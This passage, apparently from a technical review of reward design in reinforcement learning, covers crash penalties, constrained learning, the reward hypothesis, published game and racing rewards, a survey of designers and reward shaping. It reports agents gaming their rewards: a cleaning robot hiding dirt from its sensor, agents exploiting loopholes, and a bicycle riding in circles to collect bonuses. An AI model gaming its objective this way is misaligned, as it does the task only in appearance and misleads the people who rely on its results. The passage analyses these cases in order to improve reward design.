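A short horizon does little harm if the car can still brake or swerve two seconds before impact. It matters when an earlier decision, such as entering a bend too fast in a heavy truck, makes the crash unavoidable. For tasks that end, Knox advises leaving discounting out of the task definition and treating any discount in the learning algorithm as a separate setting that makes training more stable.

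### Penalties too large to learn from

A huge crash penalty makes driving worthwhile only when the risk of a crash is tiny. A designer would want that in a finished driving policy, but a beginner crashes often and may learn not to drive at all. Suppose that arriving gives a reward of 10, crashing gives −100, and staying parked gives 0. Driving then has a positive average reward only if fewer than 9.1% of trips end in a crash. An agent that still crashes on 30% of its trips averages −23 per trip, so it learns to stay parked. It then gets almost none of the driving experience it needs to crash less often.

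Knox, Allievi and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest two ways around this. The designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves. *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* instead sets the penalty at half the reward the car has collected so far in the episode, up to a maximum of 20. A car that crashes straight away receives no penalty, and one that has collected 40 or more receives the full 20. This keeps penalties small for agents that are still learning to drive, but even a well-trained agent receives no penalty for a crash at the start of a trip. Because the penalty depends on the reward collected so far, the state has to include that total if the problem is to remain a Markov decision process.

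Some learning programs undo a large penalty without the designer noticing, because they clip every reward to between −1 and 1, much as Mnih and colleagues did for Atari. Knox gives the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If staying parked earns 0, driving has a higher expected reward only if fewer than about one trip in a million ends in a collision. After clipping, the reward for a collision is −1, and driving has the higher expected reward as long as fewer than half of trips end in a collision.

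### The crash rates that published rewards imply

Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to real reward designs. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode, so Knox's team got the missing details from the papers' authors.

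For nine of the rewards, the return without discounting can be estimated for three drives. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it stays parked, and in the third it drives well until it crashes halfway. People would presumably rank the drives in that order, but under seven of the nine rewards, crashing halfway has a higher return than staying parked. The table shows three of those seven, followed by the two that put the drives in the right order.

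| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive | Driving beats parking if crashes end fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, reward for distance | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | any share of trips |
| City driving, reward for speed | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | any share of trips |
| City driving, reward for keeping to a target speed | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 | any share of trips |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 16.5% of trips |
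| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 3.8% of trips |

(For the crash in the last row, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, but their formula and their final result both correspond to about −2,342.)

The reward for distance gave 1 point per metre and deducted 0.00002 points for a collision that caused total damage, so a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress made up for it. The reward for speed gave points equal to the car's speed in kilometres per hour ten times a second, and deducted 100 points for a collision with another vehicle. At 60 km/h, the car regained those points in less than a fifth of a second. In the third design, the penalty was 50 for either a collision or running out of time, and a parked car also lost reward every second for being below its target speed.

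Arriving has the highest return in every row, so an agent that can avoid a crash has an incentive to do so and would not necessarily learn to crash on purpose. But a policy that crashed on every trip would still score higher than one that never drove.

The last two rows follow from the break-even formula. At the intersection, arriving is worth 1.8 more than staying parked and crashing is worth 9.1 less, so the break-even risk is 1.8 / (1.8 + 9.1) = 16.5% per trip. Each trip is only about 20 metres long, so that risk amounts to one collision every 0.11 kilometres. For driving through a crowd, break-even is one collision every 1.02 kilometres. It is that frequent even with a penalty of 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at v metres per second, because the trips were only about 40 metres long and standing still for the full two minutes lost the agent 120 points.

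For comparison, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017) reports 1,432 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles among American drivers aged 16 and 17. That is one crash every 112,000 kilometres. Drivers in their sixties had the lowest rate, one every 668,000 kilometres. Knox and colleagues also estimated the rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 by assuming that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, which gives one crash every 3,000 kilometres or so. The strictest of the nine rewards would therefore favour driving over parking even for a policy that crashed about 3,000 times as often as a drunk teenager. (Knox and colleagues put it at 2,000 times.)

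The comparison is rough because many minor collisions are never reported to the police, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where crashing matters little. The break-even rate is also the highest crash rate at which the reward favors driving, and a trained policy may crash far less often. These errors are still small compared with a difference of a factor of thousands.

Under the reward for distance, where a kilometre-long trip earns about 1,000 points, getting an agent to drive as safely as even a sober 16-year-old would take a crash penalty of about 113 million points. An agent that started training with such a penalty would very likely learn to stay parked.

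Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the size of a penalty depends on what people would pay to avoid the harm rather than on which value trains the agent well. Some of these prices already exist, such as the $11.6 million per statistical life that the US Department of Transportation used in 2020. Prices for a late arrival or a frightened passenger are harder to find.

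### Choosing a limit instead of a penalty

A designer may have no idea how large a crash penalty should be but a fairly clear idea of how many crashes are acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the difference between setting a penalty and setting a limit with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets a fixed fine before training. In *constrained* reinforcement learning, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

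This requires a cost function that is separate from the reward, for example 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected return of policy π, J_c is its expected total cost per episode and d is the limit. Most methods convert this into a problem without a constraint, which *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

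max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of [J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)]

The number λ is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. For any given λ, the agent learns from the reward minus λ times the cost, so λ is a crash penalty like c in the break-even formula. The difference is that λ changes during training. After each batch of episodes, the learner updates it with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

Suppose the limit is 0.05 collisions per episode, η is 10 and λ starts at 0. If the agent averages 0.45 collisions in the first batch, λ rises by 10 × (0.45 − 0.05) to 4. If it then averages 0.25, 0.10 and 0.03 in the next three batches, λ goes to 6, 6.5 and 6.3. The penalty rises after each batch in which the average is above the limit and falls when the average is below it.

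Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons for preferring this to a fixed penalty. Designers can't calculate in advance which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. And a penalty that leads to safe behaviour by the end of training doesn't ensure safety during training, which matters if a robot is learning in the real world. Recent experiments support the first point. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried eight fixed multipliers between 0.3 and 1,000 and, for each environment, chose the one with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly reduce the return. The chosen multiplier was 0.3 in one navigation task and 1 in another.

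Ray and colleagues tested constrained learning in 18 simulated environments. A simple sliding robot, a wheeled one and a four-legged one had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding things such as danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects. Their layout changed in every episode. The table gives average results on a scale where ordinary PPO, with no penalty, scores 1. TRPO is the predecessor of PPO, and CPO is a version of TRPO that recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update.

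| Method | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The multiplier nearly eliminated the excess cost, but the robots lost two-thirds to three-quarters of their return. They still incurred about a quarter of the usual cost over the whole of training, so the limit did not make learning itself safe. CPO kept most of its return, largely because it often failed to meet the limit. None of the agents had a fixed penalty, so we can't tell from this experiment how well a carefully tuned one would have done.

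Later work deals mostly with how the multiplier λ changes. Suppose a car has two routes and may crash on at most 5% of trips. The risky route returns 10 and leads to a crash on 10% of trips, while the safe route returns 8 and never leads to one. While λ is below 20, the risky route is better, so the agent always takes it and λ rises. Once λ passes 20, the agent always takes the safe route and λ falls again. The best policy within the limit takes the risky route on half of the trips, for an average return of 9, but the learner can swing back and forth without settling on it.

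*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the same kind of switching in the choice of λ. For a policy with average cost C and limit d, the part of the objective that depends on λ is λ(d − C). This is a straight line in λ, so it is lowest when λ is zero if the cost is under the limit, and when λ is as large as allowed if the cost is over. The switching happens even if the learner knows the cost exactly. The paper proposes adding a quadratic term to make λ respond gradually. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) instead uses a technique from control engineering that estimates and corrects for disturbances. It also warns that a large λ can destabilise learning.

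Agents can exceed the limit during training. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026), several agents jointly controlled the legs of a simulated robot that was supposed to stay below a certain speed. In one task, the cost was zero after 100,000 interactions, rose as the policy used up its allowance to earn more reward, exceeded the limit between 700,000 and 900,000 interactions, and then came back under it. On another robot, the method met a tight limit after a million interactions and earned more reward than two earlier methods did after ten million.

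The rising cost in the first task points to a difference between a limit and a penalty. Under a penalty, every avoided crash raises the return, whereas an agent under a limit has no reason to avoid more crashes once its cost is below d, even if it could do so while losing almost no reward. Ray and colleagues think this is appropriate because safety requirements usually have a point beyond which further improvement isn't useful. That seems right for a robot that sometimes brushes a cone. For crashes that injure people, it would make sense to combine a limit with a penalty, so that the agent still has a reason to do better than the limit requires.

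A limit that averages one collision per episode also allows ten in one episode if there are none in the next nine. Ray and colleagues mention stricter alternatives, such as limiting the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some amount, or limiting the expected cost in each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the state-by-state approach, using a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state.

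A hard cap is stricter still. In Osei (2026), *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, a simulated cleaning robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and its sensor can't tell the difference. Each hidden or undelivered piece of dirt adds 1 to the cost. The number of pieces the sensor counts as cleaned here always equals the number delivered plus the total cost. If the program stopped every episode before the cost could exceed K, the number delivered could therefore never fall more than K short of the sensor's count. Osei did not train an agent with such a cap. The agent called "constrained" had a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost, which is ordinary reward design. In a single test on one layout, it delivered two of the four pieces, compared with none without the penalty, but it had also learned from demonstrations of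 cleaning without hiding dirt.

A limit works only if the cost function counts the right things. Critics therefore say that constrained learning moves the problem of specifying good behaviour without solving it. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this criticism but reply that prohibitions should be easier to reuse than goals. A reward for assembling one product is little help in teaching an agent to assemble another, but a cost for hitting a person applies to both tasks. They present this as a conjecture and don't test it in their experiments.

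### Can one number express every task?

Sutton and Barto's *reward hypothesis* holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. The car with two routes is a difficult case for this hypothesis. The car's best policy under the 5% limit is to take each route half the time, but no ordinary fixed reward makes that mixture the only optimal policy. With such a reward, the return from the mixture is the average of the returns from the two routes. If the mixture were optimal, always taking the risky route would be optimal too, even though that breaks the limit.

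Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied the question more generally in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of whole runs. For each kind, they found tasks that no reward based only on the current state and action can express.

A simple example is a robot that passes through two doorways and must keep to the same side in both. Left twice is fine and so is right twice, but switching sides is not. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for going left and right at the first doorway, and L₂ and R₂ those at the second. Then

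(L₁ + L₂) + (R₁ + R₂) = (L₁ + R₂) + (R₁ + L₂)

If left twice and right twice both have the highest possible return, the two mixed routes must have it as well, even if the reward at the second doorway is discounted. The problem disappears if the state includes which side the robot chose first, because the reward at the second doorway can then depend on that choice. A designer can fix many apparent failures of scalar reward in the same way, by including more of the history in the state.

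A scalar reward can express how a designer weighs a crash against other outcomes, but not a strict limit on crash risk. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows that preferences can be expressed as a scalar reward only if they satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, plus a fifth about how preferences change when outcomes come a step later. One of the four is continuity, which Knox and colleagues also used for their break-even calculation. It requires that if arriving is better than staying parked, and staying parked is better than crashing, there is some crash risk at which driving and staying parked are equally good. There is no such point for a designer who insists on a limit of exactly 5%, because driving is clearly better at 5% and unacceptable at 5.01%.

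Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. A squirrel that maximises food, for example, needs perception, memory and planning. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that an agent with several aims should receive a separate reward for each. A single number fixes the trade-offs between them before training, so the agent may have to learn again when priorities change. They also thought a very capable agent that maximised one number would be dangerous, because it would ignore anything the number left out.

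Keeping the parts of a reward separate is already practical in small ways. Knox and colleagues point out that fuel prices change often, and that a car trained with fuel as a separate quantity could adjust to a new price without further training. The collision penalty could also be left unset until someone has to decide how the car should drive.

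## How are rewards written for real game and control agents?

Rewards in published systems range from one number at the end of a game to a sum of more than 20 weighted terms. Designers mostly add terms when the final result occurs too rarely for the agent to learn from it, or when the agent achieves it in a way they don't want.

### One number at the end

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Captured pieces and good positions earned nothing. Without discounting, the value of a position is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. A position from which the program wins 60% of games, draws 30% and loses 10% is worth 0.5. Knox recommends rewards whose total has a plain meaning like this. For instance, with 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected total is the probability of winning.

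A reward for the result alone also leaves the agent free to find its own methods. Dharna and colleagues quote DeepMind's David Silver on AlphaGo Zero, a Go-only predecessor of AlphaZero. During 40 days of training, it rediscovered the corner sequences that human players had refined over generations, then replaced some of them with its own, which human players now study. A bonus for playing the traditional sequences would have discouraged the agent from replacing them.

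Such a rare reward can work partly because of self-play. The opponent is always about as strong as the agent, so even early in training the agent wins some games and loses others.

### Clipped game scores

Atari games give points far more often, but on very different scales. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. Mnih and colleagues wanted the same settings to work for every game, so they clipped each reward to between −1 and +1.

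van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, explain why the scale matters to a neural network. If the values it has to predict double, the updates to its lower layers become four times as large. A learning rate that suits Pong could therefore wreck the network in a game with rewards in the thousands. When van Hasselt and colleagues measured typical update sizes in 57 games without clipping, the sizes varied by a factor of more than a million, even leaving out the most extreme 5% of games. With clipping, they varied by a factor of almost 10,000.

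A clipped reward measures how often the agent scores but not how many points it gets. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost 100 or more, according to van Hasselt and colleagues. Clipping turns both into 1, so the agent gets more reward for eating two pellets than for eating the most valuable ghost.

Their alternative, Pop-Art, leaves the rewards alone and rescales what the network has to predict. It keeps running estimates of the average μ and the spread σ of the learning targets, and trains the network on

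(target − μ) / σ

It computes a value by multiplying the network's output by σ and adding μ. Whenever μ and σ change, it adjusts the last layer so that the predictions stay the same. For example, if μ = 0, σ = 1 and the network's output for some screen is 3, the predicted value is 3. If larger rewards then move μ to 5 and σ to 10, the adjusted output is −0.2, and the predicted value is still 10 × (−0.2) + 5 = 3. Without this adjustment, every large reward would distort the predictions for unrelated screens.

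van Hasselt and colleagues tested the method on Double DQN, a refinement of DQN. The Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and scored higher than the clipped agent, which treated ghosts like pellets. In Time Pilot it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer style scored more in the long run. The researchers put this down partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which limited both agents to planning about a dozen seconds ahead.

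A reward that matches the score exactly can still lead to a lower score. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the agent with clipped rewards in 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was only 0.4%, but scores on individual games differed drastically in both directions.

Pop-Art made a larger difference when one network played all 57 games. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports that, without reward clipping, the agent's median score was 101% of human level with Pop-Art and close to 0% without it. With clipping, the medians were 110% and about 60%.

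The scale of the rewards can also determine whether an agent learns a single, very simple game. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 leaves the best policy unchanged, but *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) found that it cut the average score of A2C, a policy-gradient method, from 0.993 to 0.002 over 12 runs on a small game called Catch. With Pop-Art, A2C scored 0.996 on the same enlarged rewards. When the rewards were multiplied by 0.001, A2C played about as badly as a random policy both with and without Pop-Art, so Pop-Art helped only when the rewards were too large.

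### Many weighted events

OpenAI Five was a team of five agents that beat the world champions at Dota 2, a battle game between two teams of five "heroes", in 2019. A game takes a long time and winning depends on thousands of decisions, so the designers also rewarded events that human players generally consider good or bad. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists 21 of them, including these:

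| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Losing all health | −2 | That hero |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| Landing the final blow on a minor unit | −0.16 | That hero |
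| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | That hero |

Killing an enemy also brings gold and experience points, which have rewards of their own, so the −0.6 penalty for a kill only reduces a total that would otherwise be too high. Similarly, the −0.16 brings the total for a final blow down to about 0.4. A single weight can therefore be misleading about what the agent gains from an event.

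The health term works as an early warning of death. For a hero with a fraction x of full health, it is based on

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

which falls faster as health runs out. Dropping from 100% to 90% loses the hero 0.10, and dropping from 20% to 10% loses 0.35. The designers chose this curve once and never tuned it.

Each hero's reward is then reduced by the average reward of the enemy heroes, so that one team's gain is the other's loss. Every reward except the one for winning also shrinks by 40% for every ten minutes of play, because heroes grow so powerful that late events would otherwise dominate learning. After 30 minutes, destroying a barracks earns about 1.3, while winning still earns 5.

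The last adjustment, "team spirit", is a number τ that sets how far heroes share their rewards:

final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

If one hero earns a reward of 1 and its four teammates earn nothing, then at τ = 0.3 that hero receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. The designers ultimately wanted τ = 1 because only the team's success matters, but they started lower so that each hero could first learn from the results of its own actions. In a later training run, τ rose from 0.3 to 0.8 after about two weeks.

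In a small experiment, the designers also tried rewarding only wins and losses. To their surprise, the agent learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, with a skill rating of 155 against the program's 100. It needed far more training than an agent given the full reward, and it played the opening less well. The extra reward terms evidently sped up learning, but the experiment was too small to show whether they also improved the agent's final play.

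### Progress minus penalties

Racing agents usually earn reward for distance covered along the track. A lap is the same length for every car, but a faster car covers more distance in a given time and so earns more reward in that time. Lap time would match the true objective more closely, but it is available only once per lap.

According to *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an early agent for the racing game was rewarded only for progress, and it ground along the walls instead of braking for sharp bends. A fixed penalty for touching a wall didn't solve this, because the agent ignored a small penalty and responded to a large one by braking fully and standing still. The designers settled on a penalty that grew with the car's kinetic energy, and therefore with the square of its speed.

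Gran Turismo Sophy, its successor, raced against other cars. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe these terms, each of which has a hand-tuned weight:

| Term | How the code computes it | What it encourages or prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or 0 while off the track | Encourages fast laps |
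| Off-track penalty | Time off the track × speed squared | Prevents cutting corners |
| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall × speed squared | Prevents scraping along walls |
| Tyre-slip penalty | Grows as the tyres slide sideways | Prevents loss of control |
| Passing bonus | Distance gained on nearby cars, negative if lost | Prevents settling in behind a rival |
| Collision penalty | Applies to any contact, whoever is at fault | Prevents aggressive driving |
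| Extra collision penalties | Apply to rear-end and unsporting contact | Prevent contact that judges would punish |

Before weighting, the penalty for a tenth of a second against a wall is 1,000 at 100 km/h, 4,000 at 200 km/h and only 2.5 at 5 km/h. A beginner moving slowly along a wall therefore has little reason to stop driving. On the Sarthe circuit, where speeds are much higher, the designers made the off-track penalty proportional to speed instead of its square so that it wouldn't become too large. They also doubled it at two chicanes that were easy to cut.

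The off-track penalty even made the car faster. On the Maggiore circuit, agents trained with it averaged 114.47 seconds a lap and stayed within the track limits on 98% of laps, compared with 115.07 seconds and 90% for agents trained without it.

Wurman and colleagues added the passing bonus because an agent rewarded only for progress would follow a fast opponent and collect its reward without risking a collision. The collision penalties were harder to get right because racing rules on contact are vague, and human judges, called stewards, decide who is to blame. The designers first tried to assign blame in code, but as the code became more precise, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. For the final races, the designers penalised every collision.

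An agent's behavior also depended on its training opponents. An agent that trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, and one that trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive. Sophy's team lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70 in July 2021 and won the rematch that October by 104 to 52. Between the two events, Wurman and colleagues changed the rewards slightly, but they also enlarged the network and improved the training and the opponents, so the better result can't be attributed to the reward alone.

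Swift, a drone that races through square gates, has a shorter reward. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, define it as

reward = progress + camera aim + smooth commands − crash

The progress term is the reduction in the drone's distance to the centre of the next gate. The camera term is highest when the camera points at that gate, because the drone uses the gates to correct its estimate of its position. The command term discourages abrupt control changes. The crash term subtracts 5.0 when the drone hits a gate or the ground, which also ends the episode.

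After test flights, Kaufmann and colleagues kept the reward the same and changed the simulator. They measured how the real drone's movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones over about 50 seconds of flight, added those differences to the simulation and continued training. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Four of its ten losses came from hitting a gate and four from hitting the opponent. Swift received no information about its opponent, so a penalty for hitting one would have helped little. It also took the same risks whether ahead or behind, whereas human pilots could slow down to protect a lead.

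Recent racing agents are trained with much the same reward terms. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a reward with eight terms. One is a fixed penalty for any contact with another car. Another is a collision penalty that grows with the square of the difference in speed, so it is four times as large at a relative speed of 20 km/h as at 10. Two more penalise abrupt and inconsistent steering. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives default weights for racing against other cars in Gran Turismo 7, including 1.0 for progress and −0.5 for the speed-dependent collision term. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reports that an automated system that wrote rewards for the game mostly used the same categories.

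### How designers arrive at the numbers

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners at two large companies and two American universities who had written a reward in the past year. Twenty-two had refined their latest reward by trial and error. Fifteen had started at least partly from somebody else's reward, and ten from a performance objective for the task. To judge a reward, 18 watched the trained agent and 15 plotted a performance measure, but only two scored example trajectories (complete records of what an agent did). Seven had found their agent exploiting a loophole and changed the reward to close it.

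A navigation game in Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* shows why writing a reward can take many attempts. When the agent was rewarded for reaching a goal quickly, it dragged itself along the walls. When the designers gave too much weight to a reward for keeping away from walls, the agent went to the spot furthest from any wall and ignored the goal. Each new weight required another training run, which could take hours.

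The designers then let the software choose the weight. They set a minimum for the original reward, and the software gave more weight to avoiding walls as long as the agent's original reward stayed above that minimum. If the agent loses 1 point per second, a minimum of −15 means that it must arrive within 15 seconds. Such a limit is easier to choose than a ratio between two rewards. When they set the minimum at the agent's existing performance, the agent stayed close to the walls because a detour would have taken its reward below the minimum. With lower minimums, it kept further away.

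### Rewards that suit only one learner

People who design a reward by trial and error usually test it with a single algorithm and particular settings, so the reward may not suit other algorithms or settings. Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfitted* if it beats some alternative under the algorithm and settings used to design it, but does worse than that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

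One experiment used a grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The true objective is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

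Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards, ten agents for each, and ranked the rewards by the total number of steps on which the agent was not hungry during training. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. For comparisons between algorithms, which took longer to run, they used 107 rewards that people had written. *Kendall's τ* measures how well two rankings agree. It ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order, with 0 meaning no relationship.

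| What changed | Number of rewards | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A τ of 0.11 means that, in only about 55% of pairs, the reward that did better at the first learning rate also did better at the second. Agents trained with one reward averaged roughly 94,000 steps not hungry with a discount factor of 0.8, but only 13,000 with 0.99. PPO and A2C were the only pair of algorithms that shared a best reward, which was the true objective of 1 for each step not hungry and 0 otherwise.

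The discount results are a little hard to interpret because changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best. Changing the learning rate doesn't do this, and the rankings still barely agreed. Counting steps over all of training also favours rewards that agents learn from quickly, even if another reward would eventually lead to a better policy.

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, design rewards for this game in one-hour sessions. The participants also chose the algorithm and its settings, and those with the ten best agents earned a bonus. On average, each participant tried 4.1 rewards. All but one added rewards beyond the true objective, although every available algorithm could learn without them.

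Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted by a lenient test, which required only that one of their discarded rewards do clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that averaged 138,092 steps with Double DQN in favour of one that averaged 1,031. The discarded reward used numbers up to 1 and the final one used numbers up to 100, so scale may have been part of the problem, as it was in Catch.

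### Judging single steps

A more basic problem was that many of the rewards favoured the wrong behaviour, whatever the algorithm. Of the 30 submitted rewards, 25 had the right optimal policy when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues trace this mainly to how the participants thought about reward. Most of them (83%) ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave each a number to match. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, that not being thirsty mattered more than not being hungry, and that being both hungry and thirsty was worst. The resulting numbers were:

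| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Fed | −0.35 | 1.0 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away, as it can be on the smaller of the two grids in the study. On a lucky trip, the agent walks there without becoming thirsty (9 × 0.3 = 2.7), eats for ten steps (10 × 1.0 = 10) and walks back thirsty and hungry (9 × −1.0 = −9). The trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps. An agent that stays at the water and never eats can earn up to 8.4 in the same time.

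A reward can also work in one layout and fail in another because the length of the walk differs. Another participant gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty and 1.0 for being fed and not thirsty. The optimal policy was correct when food and water were in adjacent corners, but when they were in opposite corners, the optimal policy was to stay hungry.

### Checks before and during training

Knox notes that reward design has no established best practices yet, and Booth and colleagues didn't test whether designers who follow a particular procedure write better rewards. But several simple checks would have exposed the errors described above.

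The easiest check is to write down a few whole trajectories before training, rank them by preference and compare that ranking with their returns. Adding up the rewards for two trajectories, as above, is enough to find the fault in the eating game. Knox calls this comparison the most powerful method he knows for finding such mismatches, and it also exposed most of the faulty driving rewards in the previous section. The comparison should include risky choices as well as certain outcomes, because a crash can have the lowest return under a reward that still favours driving that often ends in one.

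Knox also advises keeping any added hints in a separate function from the reward for the true objective, and plotting both totals during training. If the total with hints rises while the true objective stays flat or falls, the hints are probably at fault. If neither rises, the agent isn't learning from the reward. Booth and colleagues likewise recommend defining two rewards, one to state the problem and one as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. Researchers can then compare algorithms on the true objective without favouring the one the hints were tuned for.

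Plots alone are not enough to catch a bad reward, though. Participants in the design sessions could see the true objective, the return under their own reward and a map of where the agent spent its time, yet 16 of the 30 submitted a reward that failed when food and water were in opposite corners. Each training run used one random layout, and only a third of the layouts put food and water in opposite corners, so a single run usually would not have shown the problem. Designers therefore need to measure the agent's performance on the true objective in a range of situations, including the hardest ones it is likely to meet.

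It also helps to log the reward after the learning software has clipped or rescaled it, and to repeat a short training run with another learning rate or algorithm before settling on the weights. For aims that are hard to measure, such as sportsmanship, designers still need people to watch the agent. Sophy's designers counted questionable collisions but also relied on stewards and test drivers to tell them when the agent was too aggressive.

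## Can hints be added to a reward without changing the goal?

A *sparse reward* comes only at rare events, such as reaching a goal. Until the agent first reaches the goal, all its episodes have the same return, so the returns don't show which actions are better. On the two-lane road this phase is short, because even random driving often gets past the barrier. Suppose instead that the road has 20 barriers, each blocking one of the two lanes, and that hitting one ends the episode with a reward of 0. If the only other reward is +1 at the end of the road, an agent that picks a lane at random at each barrier will collect it about once in a million episodes.

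Designers therefore add hints, such as a small reward for each barrier passed, a practice called *reward shaping*. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the agent as training on the sum of the task's own reward and the added one, while the designer still judges it on the task's reward alone. The policy with the highest combined return may not be the best policy for the task.

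### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the reward function favoured this behaviour. The agent earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

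The same thing happens in a corridor where the agent starts three cells from a goal worth +1, γ is 0.9, and each step closer earns a bonus of 1. Walking straight to the goal returns 2.71 in bonuses and 0.81 for the goal, or 3.52 in total. Stepping forwards and back forever returns 5.26, so an agent that maximises its return never enters the goal.

Designers still use one-sided bonuses like this. In *Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2025), an underwater vehicle earns reward for steps that make progress and loses nothing for steps that don't.

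### A bonus that cancels out

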